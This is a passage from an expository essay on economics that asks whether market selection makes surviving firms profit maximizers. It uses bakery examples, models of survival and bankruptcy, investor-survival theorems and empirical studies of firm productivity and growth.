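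| First bakery's output | Profits if the second makes 4 | Profits if the second makes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 and $20 | $9 and $18 |
| 4 | $16 and $16 | $8 and $12 |
| 5 | $15 and $12 | $5 and $6 |
| 6 | $12 and $8 | $0 and $0 |
| 7 | $7 and $4 | −$7 and −$6 |

If both bakeries make 4, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium and usually expect it of two profit maximizers. But if the first bakery makes 6, the price falls from $4 to $2. The first bakery loses $4 of profit and its rival loses $8, so the first is ahead. The rival can't catch up by maximizing profit, because its most profitable reply is to cut its output to 3, which raises its own profit to $9 and the first bakery's to $18.

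When both bakeries make 6 loaves, the price is zero, the same as the cost, and neither earns anything. Neither can get ahead of the other by changing its output, because a bakery that makes q loaves while the other makes 6 earns (q − 6)² dollars less than the other. If it makes 7, the price formula gives −$1, which represents selling a dollar below cost, and it loses more than the other because it sells more loaves.

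This happens because both bakeries sell at the same price, so the difference between their profits is the margin per loaf multiplied by the difference in their outputs. As long as the margin is positive, the larger producer earns more. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, use this to prove the result for any demand curve that crosses cost only once. They imagine a company that owns both plants and gives a fixed bonus to the manager with the higher profit. In the bakery example, this bonus would reduce the company's profit from $32 to zero.

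Amir and colleagues also found that the effect is milder when the two products differ. Suppose one bakery sells bread and the other pastry, and each extra unit of one lowers the price of the other by only 50 cents. The output that no rival can beat is still 6, but each bakery now earns $18, compared with about $23 in the Cournot equilibrium. The effect also fades as the number of firms grows, which is why Schaffer's result needs market power. With eleven identical bakeries, profit maximizers would make 1 loaf each, and bakeries that cared only about their rank would make about 1.09.

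The result also depends on selection comparing firms within the same market. Suppose many towns each have two bakeries, paired at random, and each bakery always makes either 4 or 6. A bakery that makes 4 earns $16 against another that makes 4, and $8 against one that makes 6. A bakery that makes 6 earns $12 against one that makes 4, and nothing against another that makes 6. The bakeries that make 4 therefore earn more on average, whatever the mix. They earn less than their rival in every mixed town, but they will spread if investors put money into the most profitable bakeries anywhere in the country.

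A defender of Friedman could reply that a firm that seems spiteful is sometimes maximizing its long-run profit. If rent is $10 a day, the bakery that makes 6 can pay it and a rival that makes 4 cannot. Once the rival closes, the survivor can keep making 6 and earn $36 a day, the most a single bakery could earn in the town. An owner who foresaw this would give up $4 a day until the rival closed. But that reply does not cover two bakeries that both make 6, since neither drives the other out and both would have earned more if each had made 4.

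### Copying the most profitable rival

Relative profit can matter even if no firm closes, because firms copy one another. In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, Vega Redondo (1996) studied a fixed number of firms that tend to copy whatever has been successful and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they all choose the output that would maximize profit if they could not affect the price.

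In the bakery example, suppose both bakeries start by making 4 and one makes 6 by accident. It earns more than the other, so the other copies it, and both then earn nothing. If one later tries 3, its profit rises to $9, but its rival's rises to $18. An owner who copies the more profitable bakery will therefore go back to 6, even though their own bakery earned more by making 3.

An economist who treated these two bakeries as perfect competitors, as Friedman treated the cigarette companies, would predict their price correctly. So the aggregate claim can hold for a competitive industry's price even when the industry has only two firms and neither maximizes its profit.

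However, *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that the theory fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose one bakery's costs are 10 cents a loaf lower than its rival's. When both bake 6 loaves, the lower-cost bakery earns 60 cents and its rival earns nothing. If the lower-cost bakery cuts its output to 5.9 loaves, it earns $1.18 and its rival earns 60 cents, so the rival copies the cut. Small steps like this can move both bakeries away from 6 loaves. But in experiments that Apesteguia and colleagues ran to test this, the competitive outcome still predicted the markets well.

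The length of an experiment may matter more than small differences in cost. Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 students play for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, whereas earlier experiments usually stopped after about 50 periods. The students saw everyone's output and profit but did not know how output determined profit. In markets with two firms, the Cournot equilibrium was an output of 3 per firm, and the competitive outcome was 6 per firm. Joint profit would be highest if both firms produced 0.1, the lowest output allowed.

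During the first 50 periods the median output was 4.54, well on the way to the competitive level. In the last 400 periods it was 0.28, and median profit had almost tripled. Markets with three firms changed in the same way, but less. The students had stopped copying the most profitable firm. They now tended to match the average output of the other firms, and to continue changes that had raised their profit and reverse those that had lowered it. Since rivals soon matched any increase in output, producing more no longer raised a firm's profit. The students never learned which output would earn them the most given what their rivals produced.

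Vega Redondo's result therefore depends on firms continuing to imitate one another even when doing so ruins them. The students imitated one another for a few minutes, then earned more than the textbook maximizer would. Firms in a real industry would find this harder because they have many rivals, enter and leave the market, and often cannot see one another's profits.

### The owner who pays out too much to last

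Survival can also conflict with profit for a firm that has no effect on its rivals, because money that an owner takes out of the firm can no longer protect it from a run of losses.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm whose earnings are random but positive on average, and which fails as soon as its cash reserve runs out. They defined profit as the expected total of the owner's withdrawals, discounted at the rate of interest. They rejected earnings as the measure because an owner who maximized expected discounted earnings would never withdraw anything, and investors would get no return.

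A dollar left in a small reserve is worth more to the owner than a dollar withdrawn today, because it may prevent bankruptcy, but each further dollar adds less protection. The most profitable policy is therefore to withdraw nothing until the reserve reaches a certain ceiling, and then to withdraw everything above it. Because the reserve never rises above the ceiling, there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it up before it returns to the ceiling. The firm faces this risk again and again, so it is certain to fail eventually.

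A firm is more likely to survive if its owner withdraws less. If yearly earnings have mean m and variance s, the firm starts with a reserve of y, and the owner withdraws a fixed amount w each year, with w less than m, the chance that the firm never fails is 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

Suppose a bakery earns $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the owner discounts the future at 10 percent a year. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the ceiling is about $57,000. The table compares four owners who start with that reserve.

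| Owner's policy | Chance of never failing | Expected discounted withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw everything above $57,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Withdraw $9,000 a year | 25% | $69,000 |
| Withdraw $8,000 a year | 44% | $64,000 |
| Withdraw $5,000 a year | 76% | $44,000 |

The maximizer's bakery lasts about 28 years on average. If the owner discounted the future at only 5 percent, the ceiling would be about $84,000 and the bakery would last about 121 years on average. The bakery is certain to fail in both cases, but whether anyone could observe this in a real industry depends on how impatient owners are and how much earnings vary.

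Dutta and Radner proved that failure is still certain when the owner can also choose among safer and riskier projects, provided that extra capital brings diminishing returns. When the reserve is nearly empty, a maximizer chooses projects as someone who cared only about survival would. When the reserve is near its ceiling, the maximizer picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, separately analyzes firms whose size varies and notes that even a maximizer may survive forever if something limits withdrawals to less than the firm earns on average.

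People seem to feel the conflict between profit and survival. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea 2014), participants withdrew money from a randomly changing reserve. They moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it also made survival likely, but persistently kept too much cash when it made survival unlikely. Ordinary caution about earnings does not explain this, because the paper's supplement shows that hoarding made their earnings more variable than the most profitable policy would have.

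### Which firms remain

Dutta and Radner found that investors will solve this problem, by refusing money to anyone who does not maximize profit, only if the firms they fund can offer no more than the going rate of return. In the bakery example, suppose investors put up the $57,000 and want an expected present value of at least that much in return. They would turn down the owner who withdraws $5,000 a year, but those who withdraw $8,000 or $9,000 can still offer them enough. When firms differ in how productive they can be, the better ones can usually offer more than the going rate.

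The arrival of new firms does not keep maximizers common either. Dutta and Radner proved that if each year's new firms include, on average, some that will never fail, the maximizers' share of all surviving firms eventually shrinks towards zero. Maximizers keep arriving and failing, so their number levels off, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing.

Suppose that each year 50 maximizers and 50 cautious owners, who withdraw $8,000, open bakeries like the one above. The number of maximizers levels off at about 1,400. About 22 of each year's cautious owners will never fail, so these permanent bakeries alone outnumber the maximizers after about 63 years, and by nine to one after roughly 570. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to the survivor claim if the claim is about the very long run, but a weaker one if it is about what economists would find in a survey today.

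A defender of the selection argument has other replies. If anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit, investors would fund only maximizers and the argument would hold, but any delay in copying brings the problem back. Investors might also rescue a bankrupt firm with good prospects. Dutta and Radner replied that rescue has costs, and that if these rise each time, investors will eventually let the firm fail. They left takeovers for later work, which matters because a firm that accumulates idle cash is an obvious target for someone who wants to pay it out.

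Counting firms may also be the wrong test. *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001) studies two populations whose members meet at random and can go bankrupt in any encounter. One group maximizes expected profit from each encounter, and the other maximizes the chance of surviving it. Both groups persist in the long run. Survival maximizers always make up more than half of those alive, but profit maximizers always hold at least half of the wealth and may hold nearly all of it. If a firm's output grows with its wealth, a minority of profit maximizers could account for most of what an industry produces. The aggregate claim could then be roughly true even if the survivor claim is false of most firms.

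### Average growth and typical growth

A cautious owner can also outgrow one who maximizes expected profit. Suppose a bakery chain invests all its capital each year in a venture that is equally likely to multiply it by 1.6 or by 0.5. The average factor is (1.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.05, so expected capital grows by 5 percent a year, and no other use of the money in this example has a higher expected return.

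But one good year and one bad year multiply the capital by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The typical factor per year is the square root of 0.8, about 0.894, which is a loss of more than 10 percent. After 20 years, chains that started with $100 have an average of $265, but the median is less than $11 and only one chain in four has more than it started with. The average is high because a few lucky chains become very rich.

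The chain can do better by investing only part of its capital each year and keeping the rest in cash. If it invests a fraction f, a good year and a bad year together multiply its capital by (1 + 0.6f)(1 − 0.5f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.3f². This product is largest when f is one sixth. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 years.

| Share invested each year | Average factor per year | Typical factor per year | Average after 100 years | Median after 100 years |
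|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1.008 | 1.004 | $229 | $151 |
| One third | 1.017 | 1.000 | $522 | $100 |
| One half | 1.025 | 0.987 | $1,181 | $28 |
| All | 1.050 | 0.894 | $13,150 | less than 1 cent |

The first line follows the Kelly rule, which dates from 1956. Blume and Easley describe it as the rule for repeated bets that maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. A bettor follows it by choosing the stake with the highest expected logarithm of wealth after the bet. In the long run, a chain that follows the rule will almost certainly be richer than one that always invests any other fixed share. Blume and Easley apply a similar test to investors, some of whom can be rational and still lose their wealth to others.

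Which rule takes over an industry also depends on whether firms share their luck. If a boom or slump hits every chain at once, those that invest everything shrink by about 10 percent in a typical year, and the Kelly chains soon own almost everything. If each chain has its own luck and there are very many of them, then after 20 years the chains that invest everything hold about $265 each on average, and the Kelly chains about $118. Most of the chains that invest everything are nearly broke, but as a group they are richer than the Kelly chains. As in Dutta and Sundaram's model, which rule does better depends on whether we count firms or money.

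At the other extreme, *Capitalism's Growth Imperative* finds that a firm is practically certain to go bankrupt in the long run if it consumes and invests just enough to keep its capital constant when returns are as expected. So although caution about how much to risk helps a firm last, a policy of never growing does not.

### What is being selected for

The winner in each of these models arguably still maximizes something. In Schaffer's model it maximizes its lead over a rival. An owner who outlasts Dutta and Radner's maximizers cares more about never running out of cash, and a Kelly chain maximizes the growth of its capital. Some of these aims could count as Milton Friedman's "expected returns". But if "returns" means whatever happened to help a firm survive, the claim that survivors maximize their returns is true by definition and predicts nothing.

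To make it a prediction, an economist has to say beforehand what selection rewards in the industry. If the two bakeries are under pressure to outdo each other, bread will sell at cost instead of $4. If the main danger is running out of cash, the surviving firms will hold larger reserves than their owners' interests justify, which need not change the price of bread. And if firms must live through shared booms and slumps, the survivors will put only a sixth of their capital into a venture in which a maximizer of expected profit would invest everything.

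## Whether an industry of surviving maximizers reaches the textbook equilibrium

In *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), Tjalling Koopmans questioned whether an industry's prices and output must settle where the textbook puts them if selection rewards profit and only maximizers survive. If economists believe in profit maximization because firms suffer when they depart from it, he wrote, "then we should postulate that basis itself". They should begin with a model of how firms grow and fail, and derive the industry's behavior from it. Leontief reviewed the book in *The State of Economic Science* (1958) and thought that hardly anyone could object to stating premises so clearly.

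Winter and Nelson had met part of this demand, but they held the price fixed in the case where the best rule was sure to win. Blume and Easley met it more fully in 2002 with a model in which prices change as firms grow.

### A theorem about who survives

In the model, workers supply the same quantity of inputs every period, and each capitalist owns one firm. Production takes a period, so an owner buys inputs in one period and sells the output in the next. The owner then consumes part of the revenue and spends the rest on new inputs. Nobody can borrow or invest in another person's firm, so firms grow only out of retained earnings. Each firm follows a fixed rule for what to buy and make with its money. A firm maximizes profit if its rule always gets the most revenue from that money. Prices adjust each period until everything sells, and the owners foresee them correctly.

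Let β be an owner's discount factor, the weight he gives to a dollar's worth of satisfaction next period compared with one now. Let R(t) be the revenue that the last dollar invested in his firm in period t brings in. The theorem compares two firms, h and k. Firm k's share of all capital shrinks to zero if the product

[βₖRₖ(1) / βₕRₕ(1)] × [βₖRₖ(2) / βₕRₕ(2)] × … × [βₖRₖ(t) / βₕRₕ(t)]

approaches zero as t grows, which means that k's discounted returns fall ever further behind h's. For example, if both owners have a discount factor of 0.95, and h returns $1.08 on the dollar each year while k returns $1.05, the product is about 0.49 after 25 years and 0.06 after 100.

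The proof assumes that an owner's need for another dollar rises without limit as his consumption approaches zero, and that even a tiny investment earns some return. For a maximizer to drive out a firm that does not maximize, the two owners must also be equally patient, and the other firm must not have increasing returns to investment. The maximizer's return must never be lower than the other firm's and keep exceeding it by at least some fixed proportion.

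An owner's patience can make up for a bad rule. If the discount factor is 0.98 for k's owner and 0.95 for h's, k wins in the example above, because 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029 is slightly more than 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026. The advantage is so small that k would need almost 800 years to grow tenfold relative to h.

So if owners are equally patient, the survivor claim holds in this model for any firm with a consistently better rival. But two maximizers that make different goods may each be the more profitable at different times.

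### An industry that never settles

Blume and Easley give an example with two goods, say bread and butter. From one unit of input, a bakery makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and a dairy makes 0.001 of bread and 1 of butter. Both maximize profit. Consumers want the two goods together, and a parameter ρ measures how reluctant they are to substitute one for the other. If the economy makes x units of bread and y of butter, a unit of bread sells for (y/x)^(1−ρ) units of butter.

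Take ρ = −3, so that the exponent is 4. A 1 percent increase in bread relative to butter then lowers the relative price of bread by about 4 percent. If the bakery's share of all spending on inputs is s, its share in the next period is

s × (x⁻⁴ + 0.1y⁻⁴) / (x⁻³ + y⁻³).

In the textbook equilibrium, s is 53 percent, and it would stay there if it started there. The table shows what happens if it starts at 50 percent. The last column gives consumers' loss as the percentage cut in the equilibrium amounts of both goods that would leave them equally badly off.

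| Period | Bakery's share | Bread | Butter | Price of bread, in butter | Loss to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.46 | 1% |
| 2 | 61% | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.39 | 0.65 | 8.2 | 13% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 42% |
| 5 | 36% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 13 | 18% |
| 6 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 50% |

Bread is slightly scarce in the first period, so the bakery does well and buys more inputs. It then makes too much bread, the price collapses, and the dairy grows at its expense. The next correction overshoots even further. The shares never settle at 53 percent, although neither firm breaks its rule or wastes any inputs. The economy could not make more bread without making less butter, but it keeps making the wrong mix of the two.

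Whether this happens depends on how readily consumers substitute one good for the other. If ρ is above −1.49, the swings die out and the industry reaches the textbook equilibrium. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution above 0.4, meaning that consumers cut their ratio of bread to butter by more than 0.4 percent when bread becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to butter. If ρ is slightly below −1.49, the industry alternates between two states. As ρ falls further, the industry cycles among four states, and for low enough values its path becomes chaotic.

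Blume and Easley also proved that if the owners are equally patient and at least one maximizer uses each technology, any stable resting point of the industry is a textbook equilibrium. An economist can therefore use the textbook to describe an industry known to have settled at such a point, but the survival of maximizers alone does not show that an industry has settled.

The example also depends on the owners having few choices. The baker foresees that bread will be almost worthless in period 4, but still puts his usual fraction of revenue into making it because the model gives him no other way to save. A real baker could keep cash, store flour or buy a churn. The example shows that an industry of surviving maximizers need not reach textbook prices, but it gives no reason to think that many industries behave this way.

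### How inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones

In the two-firm example, the economy at least produces efficiently. Blume and Easley then added two firms that make a more even mixture of the goods, and changed the dairy slightly. The last column of the table shows how much butter the bakery and the dairy could make if they split 100 units of input and together made as much bread as the firm in that row.

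| Firm | Bread from 100 units of input | Butter | Butter from bakery and dairy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 100 | 10 | |
| Dairy | 5 | 100 | |
| Third firm | 90 | 15 | 19 |
| Fourth firm | 30 | 70 | 76 |

The third and fourth firms are inefficient, and in the textbook equilibrium neither produces anything. Selection leads to that equilibrium as long as ρ is above −1.71. Just below that, the industry starts to alternate between two states, and once ρ falls to −1.778, the fourth firm survives permanently. At about −7.64 and below, only the two inefficient firms survive.

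This happens because steady returns compound better than returns that swing. Suppose the bakery's capital doubles in odd periods and halves in even ones, while the dairy's does the reverse. After two periods, each has the capital it started with. In every period, the fourth firm's output gives it a return equal to 27 percent of the bakery's plus 67 percent of the dairy's. Its capital is therefore multiplied by about 0.87 in odd periods and 1.48 in even ones, so it grows by 29 percent every two periods. Its return is 6 percent lower than if it split its money between the other two firms' methods, but it avoids their worst losses.

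This does not contradict the theorem, because neither the bakery nor the dairy has a consistently higher return than the fourth firm. Only the two together do, but nothing in the market makes them act together. If they merged and divided their capital sensibly, they would drive out both inefficient firms. A new firm cannot correct this alone either. In simulations with only the two inefficient firms and a very low ρ, an entrant using the bakery's method lost all its capital even when it started with a third of the economy's capital.

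### When entry moves the price

Other models do reach the textbook result. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, describes an industry in which one firm enters each period, whether or not there is profit to make. Each entrant picks an output at random, keeps it for life, and leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. If firms are small enough relative to the market and the cost of entry is low enough, the industry will very probably be close to the textbook equilibrium after a long enough time.

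The firms in this model sell similar but not identical products, so the equilibrium is monopolistic competition, in which each firm has some control over its price but newcomers keep its profit near zero. To survive, a firm needs both an output that happens to maximize its profit and costs that are among the lowest relative to the demand for its product. Luo had shown in 1995 that the same process leads to perfect competition if all the products are identical.

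This is close to a proof of Enke's argument, in which the supply of bread keeps growing until only the best bakeries can cover their costs. The cycles do not arise here because a successful firm never expands. Prices change only as small firms enter or leave, whereas in the bread and butter example a good year gives the bakery the money to flood the market. Real industries have both kinds of change, so the textbook result is more plausible where small newcomers add most of the new capacity than where existing firms reinvest large and variable profits.

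### Opening a capital market

If owners could invest in each other's firms, they would move their money out of bread before the price collapsed. Blume and Easley therefore added markets for loans and for investment in firms. When all investors forecast correctly, the economy is in the textbook equilibrium from the start. Investors never fund a firm that does not maximize profit, so there are no such firms for selection to remove. Profit maximization follows here from assuming that investors make no mistakes, which is at least as strong as the assumption about firms that selection was supposed to justify.

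Market selection has an effect only if some investors are mistaken, and then it acts on the investors. A badly run firm survives as long as the investors who believe in it have money.

In one example, the bakery and the dairy compete for funds with a third firm that makes only 80 percent of what the dairy makes from the same inputs. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5 percent of his money into the bakery and the rest into the third firm. The other investor always expects the prices of the textbook equilibrium, which would be correct if everyone expected them. This second investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise the mistaken investor eventually holds between about 29 and 62 percent of all wealth and continues to fund the third firm.

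The mistaken investor can do this because the other investor's forecasts are wrong while he is there. The second investor expects the bakery and the dairy to pay equally well, so he does not mind how he divides his money between them. When he puts slightly too little into the bakery, it pays more, and the mistaken investor owns a lot of it. Blume and Easley chose the rule the second investor uses to divide his money, and they note that similar rules can lead to the textbook equilibrium from any starting point. Their examples always reach that equilibrium if one investor forecasts correctly whatever the others do, but they thought this left unexplained where such an investor would come from.

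### Which investors keep their money

Economists had long applied Friedman's argument to investors, reasoning that people who forecast badly lose their money to those who forecast well. Their reasoning is correct if markets are complete, meaning people can bet on every possible outcome.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each day two investors divide their savings between an asset that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. One thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 60 percent. If both have logarithmic utility, they divide their savings in proportion to these beliefs. A wet day then multiplies the ratio of the second investor's savings to the first's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A wet day and a dry day together multiply it by 0.96, so after 100 wet days and 100 dry ones the ratio is less than 2 percent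 of its starting level.

The price of the rain asset is the average of the two investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If both start with the same amount, the price starts at 55 cents and moves towards 50 as the mistaken investor loses money. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes this as the market learning like a Bayesian, since wealth passes between investors exactly as probability passes between hypotheses under Bayes's rule. If nobody has the right belief, the price settles at the belief closest to the truth.

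More generally, suppose outcome s has a true probability pₛ, and an investor with discount factor β believes it is qₛ. The investor's survival index is ln β − Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ), where the sum measures the error in the belief. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. The sum is 0.020 for the investor who expects too much rain. If his discount factor is 0.98 and his accurate rival's is 0.95, he has the higher index, and the price of the rain asset goes to 60 cents.

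According to Sandroni (2000), *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that among investors who all save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody does that, the richest need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni also let investors choose how much to save, and found that if some of them forecast correctly, then among equally patient investors only the correct forecasters survive, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to any economy with complete markets whose total resources stay within fixed limits. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one theorem in their 2006 paper, about when an investor vanishes if people learn and differ in patience, but the rain example does not need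 that theorem.

The best-known dissent came from Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann, who studied "noise traders", people who trade on mistaken beliefs. They showed in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher average returns than traders with accurate beliefs because they take more risk. In 1991 they argued that although any one noise trader will probably do badly, a lucky few will do so well that the group's share of wealth rises.

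Blume and Easley replied that this works only with an unlimited number of traders. The bakery chains that invested everything each year show why. They had an average of $13,150 after 100 years, but more than half of that average comes from chains with at least 76 good years. Fewer than one chain in a million has that many, so a group of a thousand will almost certainly include none. Any fixed number of noise traders will also eventually include none lucky enough to keep up the group's average.

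Blume and Easley thought noise traders could survive more simply if nobody could bet against them. In their example, two people can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes it will triple. Given their tastes, the first saves a quarter of his wealth and the second saves three eighths. Both get the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the other's grows by half each period. If they start equal, the accurate investor has about 2.5 percent of their combined wealth by the tenth period. Neither has chosen badly given what he believes. The accurate investor would gain by betting that the asset won't triple, but the market offers no such bet. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2006) found more generally that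 a range of beliefs survives when markets are incomplete, however patient the traders are.

Market prices can also be accurate when none of the surviving traders has the right beliefs. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that if traders naively adjust their beliefs towards market prices, prices can become more accurate than the best-informed trader. The aggregate claim can therefore hold without individual accuracy, even though it can fail in an industry where every firm maximizes.

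### Learners in a changing market

Researchers have recently studied which ways of learning survive. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, presents a simple model in which careless traders last because careful ones make prices safer for them. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove a more general result using regret, a measure from computer science. A learner's regret is the logarithm of the wealth it would have had under the best fixed investment rule, chosen with hindsight, minus the logarithm of the wealth it has. They prove that a learner survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant.

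This standard is harsher than the usual one in computer science, which counts a learner as successful if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero. A learner whose total regret grows like ln t easily meets the usual standard, but its wealth relative to a rival with constant regret shrinks like 1/t, falling to about a thousandth of its initial value after 1,000 periods. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of models, one of them true, has constant expected regret and drives such a learner out. If the list contains only close approximations to the true model, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time and the learner drives the Bayesian out instead.

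The winner in a stable market may also do badly when conditions change. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two models, one in which it rains on 40 percent of days and one in which it rains on 60 percent. After 1,000 days at 40 percent, it has almost ruled out the 60 percent model. If the climate then switches to 60 percent, it will need about another 1,000 days to give the two models equal weight again. Easley and colleagues propose a small change to the updating rule that stops the weight on any model from getting too close to zero. The modified learner still has constant regret while conditions are stable, so it can survive against the exact Bayesian, and its regret grows only logarithmically when conditions shift. A market that had always been stable might therefore contain both kinds of learner, and their wealth would not show which could cope with a change.

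## How strongly real markets reward better firms

Selection can change an industry only as fast as its better firms outlast and outgrow the others. If markets reward better firms strongly, those firms should survive more often and grow faster than others in the same industry. Economists can measure both with records of individual factories and companies.

Most of this research ranks firms by productivity, meaning output per unit of input. Labour productivity is value added (revenue minus the cost of materials and other purchases) per worker. Total factor productivity compares output with all the labour, machinery, materials and energy used to produce it. Neither shows whether a firm maximizes profit, since a bakery can make bread cheaply and still charge the wrong price. These studies measure how strong selection is, which matters to the survivor claim, but they don't test the claim itself.

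### Improvement within firms and shifts between them

An industry becomes more productive when its firms improve and when the better firms gain a larger share of it. Suppose bakery A makes 10 loaves an hour per worker, bakery B makes 6, and each employs half of the town's bakers, so the average is 8. A year later A makes 11 loaves and employs 60 percent of the bakers, while B still makes 6. The average is now 9.

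To divide this gain, let sᵢ be a firm's share of the workers and πᵢ its productivity. The change in the average is

Σ s̄ᵢΔπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢπ̄ᵢ,

where Δ means the change over the year and a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is the improvement within firms, here 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 loaves. The second is the shift between firms, here 0.1 × 10.5 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.45 loaves.

Economists usually treat the second sum as the contribution of selection. But if B had copied A's methods, the formula would have counted all of B's improvement as "within", even though Alchian considered such imitation part of the same evolutionary process. A small shift between firms therefore doesn't show that good methods fail to spread.

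### Which factories close

Most records give a factory's output only as revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. One sells 1,000 cubic yards at $60 a yard and the other sells 800 at $75. Both take in $60,000, so their revenue productivity is the same, but the first plant's physical productivity is 25 percent higher.

*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson 2005), the working version of a 2008 article, studies eleven American products that vary little in quality, such as white bread, cardboard boxes and ready-mixed concrete, and for which both prices and quantities were available. The data come from censuses taken every five years between 1982 and 1997. About one plant in five closed between one census and the next.

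They also estimated a demand curve for each product, which let them measure how much more or less a plant sold than others would have at the same price. A plant one standard deviation above average sold about three times as much as an average plant would have at that price.

Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand helped much more. With demand held constant, a plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close within five years, compared with 5.0 points for a plant one standard deviation above average in demand. Studies that use only revenue tend to understate the effect of efficiency, because efficient plants charge lower prices. When Foster and colleagues held price constant instead of demand, the effect of efficiency rose to 1.6 points, still about a third of the effect of demand.

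Friedman could accept this result, because he argued that markets select for profit, and a plant with many customers is profitable. But the result makes survival a poor guide to how well a firm is run. A concrete plant may last because a city is growing around it, and a rival elsewhere can't copy that. Foster and colleagues could not tell how much of the demand measure came from location, weak local competition or remaining differences in quality. Because the measure depends on how much a plant sells, it may also pick up other advantages of large plants.

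New plants were more efficient than established ones, but they charged lower prices, so much of this advantage did not show in revenue figures. On average, productivity rose by 5.1 percent over five years. Improvement within surviving plants contributed 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the method. The replacement of closing plants by new ones contributed about 1.35 points, or roughly a quarter of the total. Shifts among the plants that stayed open contributed little.

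### Which firms grow

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, examined growth among Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using data up to 2004. Within narrow industries such as textile weaving and machine tools, sales growth hardly varied with labour productivity. More productive firms had clearly higher profit margins, but firms with higher margins grew hardly any faster. In these industries, the argument from retained earnings therefore fails at the step Winter had questioned, that profitable firms use their profits to expand.

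These researchers then asked how much of the variance in firms' growth could be explained by their productivity. The share could range from zero, where knowing a firm's productivity would not help predict its growth, to 100 percent, where it would predict growth exactly. Bottazzi and colleagues concluded that the share was typically below 5 percent, and later papers by members of the group cite a range of 3 to 5 percent.

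That figure is probably too low. To compute their index, they multiply the estimated effect of productivity by the ratio of the two standard deviations and square the result. The index is therefore already a share of the whole variance, and it averages about 12 percent in each country. They treated it as a share of only the variance that their model explained, which was roughly a quarter of the total, and so arrived at about 3 percent.

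On the literal definition, their result is close to that of *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), which studied 36,144 manufacturers in four countries from 2000 to 2007. The figures below are medians across industries.

| | France | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Share of productivity growth from shifts between firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
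| Share of variance in yearly sales growth explained by productivity | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Share of variance in average growth over several years explained by productivity | about 10% | about 15% | about 10% | about 15% |

Selection was no stronger in the United States and Britain, which people often regard as having freer markets, than in France and Germany. But the American firms were all listed on the stock exchange, so they may not represent smaller American companies.

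Nearly all of the explained variance came from changes in productivity. In a typical industry, a firm that became 10 percent more productive grew about 2 percentage points faster that year, but the advantage disappeared the next year if its productivity stayed at the new level. A firm's level of productivity explained almost nothing, although most models of selection predict that firms with a high level will keep outgrowing the rest. This was true even in Britain, where a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one the same distance below it.

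The link with changes in productivity may also exist partly because growth raises productivity. A firm that wins a large order and hires nobody will show higher sales and higher value added per worker in the same year. Dosi and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and pointed out that, if so, the true effect of productivity on growth would be even weaker than they estimated.

### New American firms

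Most of these studies cover established manufacturers, so they may miss firms' early years, when selection is harshest. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) uses a survey that followed American businesses founded in 2004 for their first eight years. The survey covers services as well as manufacturing and records which firms closed permanently, so a successful firm bought by another does not count as a failure.

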